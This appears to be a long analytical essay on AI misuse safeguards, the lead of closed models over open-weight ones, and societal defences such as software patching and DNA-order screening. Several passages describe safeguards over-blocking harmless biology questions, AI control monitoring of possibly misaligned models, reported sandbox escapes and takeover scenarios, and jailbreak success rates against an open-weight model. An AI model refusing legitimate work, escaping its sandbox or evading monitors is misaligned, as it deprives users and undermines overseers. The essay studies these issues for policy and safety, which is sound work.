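Wrongly blocked questions are a bigger drawback. The 2026 classifiers refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic in Anthropic's tests, but most customers never ask about biology, so that average understates the effect on biologists. The protections on Fable 5 were also much broader. Anthropic said at the launch that it had deliberately made them cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent users to the weaker model. He also noted that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could rule out the model for people who handle confidential material.

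Anthropic soon relaxed these rules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring risky work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently thought that most of the earlier blocks, which had hindered many researchers for a few months, weren't worth the trouble they caused. The remaining blocks fall most heavily on virologists and toxicologists, some of whom work on vaccines and treatments. If these researchers move to open-weight models, Anthropic loses customers without improving safety.

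Human review takes a lot of time because dangerous queries are so rare. In Greenblatt's example, the monitor can send 0.1% of queries to specialists. If one biology query in a million is dangerous, the specialists read about 1,000 innocent queries per million, and the monitor sends them the dangerous one only 5% of the time. On average, they read 20,000 innocent queries for each dangerous one they find. Better classifiers reduce this work, but METR points out that building them takes months of engineering.

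Of the burdens that safeguards impose, Karnofsky worried most about the attention they take from people across the company. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them working when either changes. Other staff deal with complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers deserve exemptions, and make sure partners who sell Claude on their own platforms apply the same rules. Many of these people have other priorities and their own views about what is dangerous. Karnofsky said the company's safety policy gave them a common goal, and that Anthropic wouldn't have reached the level of robustness it did without something like it.

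But he was quite uncertain whether this was worth all the energy and priority it received. He pointed out that the very worst outcomes that people in AI safety worry about don't include novices making chemical or biological weapons with AI help. His doubt carries some weight because he helped run the policy and could have presented the result as a success. It was also part of his case for changing the policy, which a later section discusses.

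Karnofsky's doubt is about the effort as a whole, not the value of further work. Anthropic has already done much of the work of designing the classifiers and connecting them to its products, so adding protection against a new threat should now take less work than adding the first one did. But the easiest gains are probably gone, and another engineer may add little to a classifier that withstood 1,700 hours of attacks. Further work looks more valuable where coverage is missing, as it was for the contractors, or where banned users can easily return.

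### Benefits that don't depend on stopping misusers

Safeguards let a company sell models it would otherwise have to restrict. Anthropic said it made Fable 5 generally available because its safeguards had become robust enough. Without them, the company could have limited the model to selected partners and lost a lot of revenue, or released it and risked being blamed for a disaster. Companies also have a legal reason to use safeguards, since the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

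These motives weaken the case for spending scarce safety effort on safeguards. If a company will pay for basic protections to win customers and satisfy regulators, someone who joins mainly to reduce risk may only do work that another engineer would have been hired to do. That person would do more good on work with little commercial value, such as investigating the few users who seem most dangerous.

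Greenblatt thinks the main reason to work on safeguards is that it may help with misalignment. Some of the methods resemble those of AI control, which aims to limit what a possibly misaligned model can do. In both, an automated monitor examines a huge number of actions and people review the few most suspicious. A team that learns to use limited human review well against misuse could apply the same skill to an AI agent working inside the company. However, catching a misuser lets the company ban one person, while catching a model that is deliberately working against its developer reveals a problem that probably affects every copy of it.

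It is unclear how much work on misuse safeguards helps with misalignment. Redwood Research describes the transfer to AI control as good, but Greenblatt also expected the solutions to misuse and misalignment to be mostly separate in practice. He thought safeguards work could reduce misalignment about as much as working on Anthropic's alignment science team, especially if the person chose projects for that purpose. His default advice was still to join that team. This benefit is therefore a much stronger reason to work on general monitoring than on a classifier that recognises questions about one group of viruses.

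Other companies can also copy good safeguards. Orr said that Anthropic's practices had meaningfully influenced him when he worked at Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. Publishing helps other companies copy them, because a company that learns how to run classifiers at a fortieth of the cost has one more reason to use them. Orr's experience is only one example, though, and he was recruiting for the team when he mentioned it.

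The commenter who had criticised his recruitment post doubted that Anthropic's protections would spread to other companies' models. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models and four of them have perfect safeguards. Anyone who wants to misuse a model can go to the fifth company, so the other four companies' safeguards prevent very little until the fifth adds its own.

The situation in mid-2025 was close to this. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with access to models reported little difficulty in getting information that could help with biological misuse, despite the safeguards. They could choose among models from several companies, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model to which Anthropic had applied its stronger protections. Companies have added safeguards since then. But as long as one leading closed model lacks them, persuading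 its developer to adopt an existing classifier will probably prevent more harm than improving the best one.

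## What a lead of some months is worth

Closed models have only a short lead over open-weight ones, but some people think it is valuable. They argue that safeguards on closed models are the only protection while a dangerous ability is new, and that the lead gives society time to prepare. Some also expect closed models to stay far enough ahead to catch and defeat attacks made with open ones.

### While an ability is new

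When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, nobody knows at first how much harm it could do, and finding out can take longer than the model's lead over open-weight models lasts. Active Site ran its laboratory trial with novices in the summer of 2025 and published the results about half a year later. A company that waits for such results before adding safeguards may not see the results until an open-weight model has the same ability. If it adds safeguards at once and the danger turns out to be small, it can relax them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology blocks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, warn that once a developer has published a model's weights, even policymakers may be unable to fix a problem.

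This argument matters most if the newest abilities do the most damage. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe thinks they may not. In his view, no single difficult task holds most criminal hackers back, so a good enough model they can run privately could help them at many stages of an attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2 stalled partway through a long attack, but this only partly answers Saxe, because he has in mind people who direct the model from one stage to the next. If he is right, safeguards on the most capable closed models protect against the smaller part of the problem.

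### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly once some model has reached it. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

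Misuse depends on a fixed level of ability. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid remains dangerous however much better other models become. A government trying to stop this ability from spreading could start by watching a few large developers, but as such models became cheaper to develop, it would have to control more and more people and computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil make anyone with a large enough plot of land a suspect. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious groups by tracking chips, securing weights and adding safeguards. She thinks that trying to prevent the spread indefinitely would fail and threaten people's freedom, though she doesn't oppose any of these measures.

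Toner would rather use the buffer to make society harder to attack. In her account, the buffer starts when people can clearly forecast an ability, which may be before any model has it, and ends when the ability is widely available. Society can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier or delaying open releases. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already started, because OpenAI had warned that its models were close to having that ability.

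Suppose defences against an ability take 12 months to complete and closed models lead open-weight ones by five months. If defenders start when the closed model arrives, attackers can use an open-weight model for seven months before the defences are complete. If a forecast lets defenders start three months earlier, that gap shrinks to four months. Safeguards on the closed model prevent five months of harm in both cases, so early forecasts don't make them less useful unless defenders start more than seven months before the closed model arrives.

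Toner argues against relying on restricted access forever, but her plan depends on closed developers preventing misuse for a while. If a company releases a dangerous model without effective safeguards, attackers can use it immediately, and the buffer ends months before a comparable open-weight model arrives.

Toner isn't confident that adaptation will work. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, or companies that run critical infrastructure could find it too hard to change their practices. She also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than people, so she is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. A supporter of alignment research could cite this as a reason to put scarce effort into alignment.

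### Project Glasswing

In 2026 Anthropic tried to use its lead to give the software industry time to prepare. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered good enough at security research to make this necessary (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). It gave access only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Constellation Research, *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push*, 2026).

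Restricted access, not classifiers, protected the public at this stage. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. Better safeguards would have made the lead more useful, because many more defenders could have used the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic had started with about 50 partners and was adding about 150, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

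Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were of high or critical severity.

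Fixes came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers. The maintainers had fixed 75, though many of the reports were recent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic put the average time for a fix at two weeks, but this presumably covers only the flaws already fixed, which leaves out the slowest cases.

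The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But Mythos did better than other models in at least one test of attacking, where it was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

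Progress was still slow in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of Anthropic's figures by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck:

| Flaws on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entries in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
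| Of these, with maintainers but not yet publicly fixed | 4,866 |
| Of these, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Of these, publicly fixed | 217 |

Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger but marked only 15 as fixed. The ledger evidently leaves out many fixes, since Mozilla alone had made more fixes by May than the ledger lists. But most of the reported open-source flaws seem to have remained unfixed.

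Part of the delay was at Anthropic, whose staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by early October. Poor reports also wasted maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had analysed 34 of them, and had found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

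Companies that fixed their own code were faster. In three weeks, users of another Anthropic tool, Claude Security, fixed more than 2,100 flaws with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that many defenders lack people to check and install fixes, and that early access to a better model does little to relieve that shortage.

### When the lead ran out

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, after the two weeks of testing with security partners described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By then, the original Glasswing partners had had access to Mythos Preview for a little under five months, and those who joined in June for less than three. The US government also blocked access to Mythos for part of June, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. At the beginning of June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to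 12 months, so the first open-weight one came sooner than Anthropic's partners might have expected.

GLM-5.3 was less reliable than the best closed models in long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model. But Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple methods that all failed against Claude models with safeguards.

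Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can use the code to work out the flaw and exploit it in the meantime. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The model built web pages that read a file from a visitor's computer, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project, including preparation, cost over $100,000. Similar spending on Chrome produced no working attack.

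The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in late October after the researchers reported it. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview more successfully than most, but its users were still exposed when an open-weight model caught up. So a defender that uses the lead well may still need to change how it releases software.

It is hard to tell how much harm the delay prevented. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 reached the same level. By the end of the month, after a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October", he was less comfortable with the word "fine". He still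 largely defended his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), pointing out that finding a flaw is only one step, since an attacker using the Firefox method must also get people to visit the page.

Lambert's comparison has a weakness, because defenders had already spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws when GLM-5.3 came out. An uneventful September could mean that Mythos was never very dangerous, or that the delay gave defenders enough time. Garrity's finding that attackers were exploiting almost none of the publicly catalogued Glasswing flaws fits either explanation. Attacks can also take more than a month to be discovered.

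Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought a few weeks might have been enough for defenders such as Mozilla that control their own software. The open-source figures suggest that a few weeks is too short for much of the software that other companies depend on. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect biology to be harder still, because vaccines, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure take a long time to prepare.

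### Closed models as defenders

Closed models might also protect people by stopping attacks made with weaker ones. Kokotajlo suggested this in the comments under *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”...*, a post that criticised his scenario for ignoring open models. He thought that by the time a group building a biological weapon had a capable open-weight model, an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military, with access to American intelligence data. He expected these systems to catch or contain the group. He said he wasn't confident about this.

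The post's author thought this conflicted with the scenario itself. In *AI 2027*, a closed model in February 2028 can plan the release of mirror life, an artificial form of life that could destroy the biosphere. If open models are a year behind, almost anyone could get such a plan by February 2029. The author asked why an ability that was terrifying one year would not be worth mentioning the next.

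One reply was that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, a year is long enough to make the older model irrelevant. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that this depends on how fast AI improves. The danger of an ability depends on the defences against it, so the two halves of the scenario can be consistent. But knowing how to stop an organism isn't enough if people haven't yet built the equipment to do it.

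People also disagreed about how many attackers to expect. One person defending the scenario replied that few groups want to build extremely deadly viruses. This person would have been much more concerned to learn of ten groups that wanted to build them and lacked only the knowledge an AI model could provide.

In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, the critic returned to the exchange. The post objects that watching users of open models all over the world would be difficult, that *AI 2027* never mentions such surveillance, and that few AI leaders would publicly support it. Amodei, for example, has suggested treating some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI as a crime against humanity. The post also argues that closed models aren't far enough ahead for defenders to be ready in time.

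The objection about surveillance is stronger for biology than for hacking. To stop someone from building a weapon in a private laboratory, a defender has to find them. A company can use a strong model to look for flaws and intruders in its own network without knowing anything about possible attackers. But as Glasswing showed, having the stronger model doesn't help much until people install the fixes.

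In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander applies the lead to open-weight AI systems that might try to take over, rather than to people who misuse them. If closed models are aligned, he argues, a lead of about six months gives them time to warn people and plan a response. He finds human misuse more troubling, but expects the first small disaster to make governments restrict open-weight models. He thinks AI will make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly, so an early attack would probably serve as a warning. He accepts that attacks may be so rare, and progress so fast, that nobody attempts one between those two points.

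Alexander's argument assumes aligned closed models, yet he also writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. People who depend on closed models to detect attacks and run defences need those models to reliably pursue their intended goals. Using the lead this way is therefore a reason to do alignment research. It is also a reason for misuse safeguards, but mainly because they keep attackers from using a model as good as the defenders'.

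### When progress speeds up

A lead of a fixed number of months means a larger difference in ability when models improve faster. Epoch AI's average gap of four months in early 2026 corresponded to about 8 points on its index, or 2 points a month. If models improved three times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the difference would be about 24 points. So far, the number of points per month in Epoch's averages hasn't risen. The earlier gap was three months and about 7 points, or about 2.3 points a month.

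The table shows the effect for a five-month lead, assuming that one new dangerous ability appears each time models become able to do tasks twice as long.

| Time for task length to double | How much longer closed models' tasks are | Months to prepare for each ability | Average number of abilities to prepare for at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 5 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 3.2 times | 5 | 1.7 |
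| 1.5 months | 10 times | 5 | 3.3 |

Faster progress makes safeguards on new abilities more important, because attackers who get past them gain much more than an open-weight model could give them. Faster progress also helps people who plan to defend themselves with closed models, since those models would be further ahead of open-weight ones. This is why Kokotajlo can expect a one-year lead to be decisive during very rapid progress, while a similar lead looks modest today.

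But defenders get no extra months, and they have more threats to prepare for. AI can speed up some of their work, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write fixes. AI helps less when a hospital has to test an update before installing it, or a factory has to make protective equipment. Toner says she doubts her strategy would be enough if several new threats arrived at once.

The lead might also change. Open developers may fall further behind if closed developers use their best models to speed up their own research and keep those models private. But a large difference in ability could disappear in a few months if open developers can copy each advance with few resources.

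### Abilities that open models already have

The case for safeguards gets weaker once an open-weight model can do the same work. From then on, safeguards prevent only the harm that doesn't move to the open model, which on the earlier estimates is 20 to 50% for organised criminals and 5 to 20% for states. They also still hinder defenders. If Claude refuses to help a security researcher test an attack on Firefox, an attacker can still use GLM-5.3, which did this work for Ament and colleagues without refusing. Anthropic already exempts verified security professionals from some of its cyber safeguards for similar reasons.

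Further effort on safeguards is easier to justify for abilities that only closed models have, and these keep changing. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Whenever a strong open-weight model comes out, a company could review its safeguards, stop improving those for abilities the open model has matched, and move the engineers to safeguards for newer abilities. It would need more than one test score to decide that an open model has matched an ability. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, better than Fable 5 according to Axios, but it completed fewer than a quarter of Irregular's long attacks. In biology, nobody has measured how far open models trail, so a company has little basis for deciding that they have caught up.

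## Defences in society that work whichever model an attacker uses

Once an open-weight model can help with an attack, any remaining protection has to work without the model developer's cooperation. Software updates, checks on DNA orders and vaccine stockpiles all work this way. People who leave work on closed-model safeguards could also work on these defences instead of alignment research.

### Where a measure interrupts the path to harm

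*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) divides the path from an AI system to harm into five stages. A developer creates an ability (development), people get access to it (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (use), that use achieves its first aim (initial harm), and wider damage follows (impact).

Misuse safeguards act on the first two stages by changing what a model will do or who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "adaptation" for measures that act on the last three stages. These measures do not depend on limiting which abilities exist or who has them, so they keep working after a developer publishes a model's weights, although there may be more attacks to handle.

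Adaptation measures can prevent harmful use (avoidance), stop it from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). In one of the paper's examples, a criminal who wants secret files from an arms manufacturer uses a general-purpose model to write spear phishing messages (emails tailored to trick particular people).

- **Avoidance:** The company makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find. The government makes punishment likely enough to put some criminals off.
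- **Defence:** The criminal sends the emails anyway. The company has trained its staff to recognise them and installed software that warns of suspicious messages. Only a few people can open the most sensitive files, and they need a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy:** The criminal gets the files and sells them to a foreign state. The company had put false documents among the real ones, so the buyer can't rely on them. Governments can also give experts less reason to work for the foreign state, which may need their know-how to use the documents.

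No single measure has to be very good if several work together. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the harm that reaches them, an eighth of the original harm remains. This assumes that their failures are independent, but a criminal skilled enough to get past one measure may be more likely to get past the others.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that any of them is worth its cost. They also warn that knowing what to do isn't enough, since society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking even after they were widely understood.

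### The case for resilience

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell. They judge how extraordinary a measure is by how much it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

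Their main objection, which Toner shares, is that restrictions on AI would have to keep getting harsher. Nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, since the basic methods are public. A government trying to keep attackers from gaining an ability would need to control open-weight releases, then access to closed models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be worse if society had relied on them instead of preparing.

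They support the argument with the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. The response was better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws. Free tools have for years found flaws on a scale no person can match, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best.

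This history doesn't show that defenders will adapt fast enough this time. Older testing tools could find flaws, but a person still had to turn them into attacks. GLM-5.3 can do that too. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change won't be smooth, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also think that testing models before release could give defenders more time, if governments do it well.

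Governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government does badly, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This neglect makes it less likely that defences will be ready in time, but it also means that one more competent person or organisation could make an unusually large difference.

### Software

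AI has already made some defenders much faster. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model had found 81 more and suggested fixes for them.

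Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains why this could matter beyond one browser. Attackers have had the advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect more code than they can thoroughly check. Developers have therefore tried to make attacks expensive rather than impossible. If AI can find nearly all the flaws in a program, the attackers' advantage shrinks. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. So Firefox may not contain an endless supply of stranger flaws that only a better model would find.

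A fix protects users only once it reaches them. In the Firefox study from the previous section, GLM-5.3 turned fixes that had not yet reached users into attacks for about $1,000 each. Ament and colleagues imitated an unsophisticated attacker who knew only what was public when each version came out, and they gave the model up to 48 hours per version.

Firefox and Chrome now deliver updates every week. A fix that becomes public just after one update may wait seven days for the next, so an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to work out how to exploit the flaw would have at least five days to use it, and longer against anyone who installs updates late. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them and move them from test versions to the main release faster. They make no claim about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. They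 also don't treat their failure to exploit Chrome as strong evidence that the browser is safe, since a better model or better instructions might succeed.

Keeping source code private offers only limited protection. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 Windows security updates without the source code, and it built complete attacks from 8 of them. It also built complete attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes.

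The time defenders need varies widely, even within cybersecurity. A browser company can deliver a fix to most users within days because it controls the update system. A small water utility may have nobody to install a fix or check that it won't stop the pumps. Nouri argued in *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) that small utilities, schools and local governments need tools that others have already tested, along with instructions for installing them. This help would be useful whether an attacker used GLM-5.3 or a closed model.

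### DNA orders

To build a virus from its genetic sequence, a person needs DNA and usually buys it from a company that makes it to order. The company can check both the sequence and the customer. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) describes an assessment of more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack. DNA orders looked the most promising, because nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA and few other purchases reveal as much about the buyer's intentions.

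For two decades, screening of synthetic DNA orders was mostly voluntary. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

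The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't cover privately funded buyers, and a later administration could change them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to test the screening software, but only as far as its funding allows. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about orders too short for the rules to cover, and that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about benchtop machines that laboratories already own. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to all American suppliers.

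The policy may also affect suppliers abroad. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. The Institute for Progress cites a German supplier that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to stay eligible for American research grants. But about a third of the world's roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, compared with a quarter in the United States.

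The Institute for Progress wants 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, with 90% of them able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. In its model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% brings almost no benefit, because a buyer can still easily find a supplier that doesn't screen. The benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60%.

Even the 2030 targets wouldn't stop a persistent buyer if suppliers did nothing except refuse orders. If a buyer picks suppliers at random, each order has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of failing, so someone who tries three suppliers has a 63% chance of getting the DNA. If half of buyers give up or get caught after each failed order, only about 44% ever succeed, however often the rest try again. Reporting suspicious buyers to the police therefore matters as much as refusing their orders, and so does keeping buyers from learning which suppliers don't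 screen.

Screening is cheap compared with most alternatives. A study cited by the Institute for Progress found that AI reduced the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18. A British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. Any such estimate depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows.

Screening also needs constant updating. Monrad, Janika and Tessa write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, because methods for assembling short pieces of DNA have improved, and that AI agents may defeat many current checks unless suppliers update them. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds much of this work. They say they would prioritise screening less if it became less reliable than they had hoped, which makes their optimism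 about it more credible.

### Detection, protective equipment and vaccines

If screening fails, the next defence is to detect an outbreak early. The main American system tests wastewater for traces of disease, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has spent more than $500 million of emergency money on it. Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February that the system seemed to have escaped a funding crisis, but the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) later warned that the CDC would have no money to sustain it after 30 September. A bipartisan bill from two senators would expand the system, according to Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.

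Such testing usually looks for known diseases. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal a new or engineered pathogen. The CDC's 2027 budget request includes such sequencing at ports of entry. The Institute for Progress's *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* proposes a national system that would cost up to $100 million a year and take two to three years to build.

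Masks and other protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Their usefulness in the first weeks depends on how much a country has already stored, since everyone tries to buy them once an outbreak starts. Vaccines take longer, and the Institute for Progress expects developing and deploying them to take years even with AI's help. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, but low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. AI can speed up vaccine design, but regulators still have to approve the vaccine and factories have to make billions of doses.

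US health agencies want far more funding than they have, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. BARDA, the agency that pays for the development of emergency vaccines and treatments, has $1.8 billion for 2026. Its proposed budget for 2027 is $13.7 billion, more than seven times as much.

| Defence | State in 2026 | Realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | New US rules for federally funded buyers | October 2027 in the US; 2030 target for 80% of suppliers worldwide |
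| Early detection | Wastewater testing short of money; sequencing at ports of entry in the 2027 budget request | 2–3 years for a national sequencing system |
| Stockpiled equipment, drugs and vaccines | $750 million for the national stockpile; $2.1 billion sought for 2027 | Quick to distribute, but only if bought beforehand |
| New vaccines | $1.8 billion for BARDA; $13.7 billion sought for 2027 | Years, and longest in poor countries |

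Even if closed models have a five-month lead in biology, it would therefore cover only a small part of the time needed to prepare. The agencies may not get the money either. In April the president asked Congress to cut the health department's discretionary budget by 12.5%.

### Whether open models help the defenders

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models (Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter. The letter accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that open models allow many teams to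 find and fix flaws. It also argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

Amodei, whose company hadn't signed, disputed this in Anthropic's reply a few days later. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example was a weaponised virus, which would take years to defend against. He wanted pre-release testing to settle such questions.

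Both sides have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

The letter is more convincing about software. A company can run GLM-5.3 on its own code before an attacker does, without asking Anthropic for permission or sending its code to anyone. Fasano and colleagues, who criticised the model's weak safeguards, also accepted that defenders can benefit from it. Fox Business' *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* reports that Nvidia, Palantir and others have formed an alliance to share open security technology. As with Glasswing, though, a better model helps little where nobody has time to install the fixes.

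Amodei is more convincing about biology. A virus spreads without further effort by the attacker, while defenders have to detect it and then reach billions of people. A vaccine researcher with an open-weight model may design a candidate sooner, but that shortens only one of the delays. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also faces physical obstacles, such as getting materials and equipment. These obstacles do give defenders a chance, but DNA screening, one of the most important, still has large gaps.

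Pre-release testing can show whether a model helps someone plan an attack but not how quickly a government will distribute a vaccine, so it can't fully settle the disagreement.

### Waiting for a small attack

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander advises people worried about misuse not to fight open-weight models now, because he expects governments to restrict them after a first small disaster. He thinks 9/11 and COVID-19 show that voters resent paying to prepare for a threat but demand strong action once it has hurt someone. A campaign for early restrictions would use up political influence and probably still fail.

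For hacking, this means accepting some expensive break-ins before the government responds. For bioterrorism, Alexander relies partly on the attackers' incompetence. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups, the median number of deaths is zero, and most classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale to mass killing. So the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. He thinks that would be enough to make the government panic.

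Alexander's strongest counterargument to his own view is that AI may go from making attacks slightly deadlier to making them vastly deadlier before anyone attempts a small one. If this takes a year, and attempts happen at random and average one every two years, the chance that none occurs in that year is about 61%. If AI makes attempts more common and they average two a year, the chance falls to about 14%. Alexander expects attempts to become more common, and thinks that hacking would attract enough attention even if they didn't.

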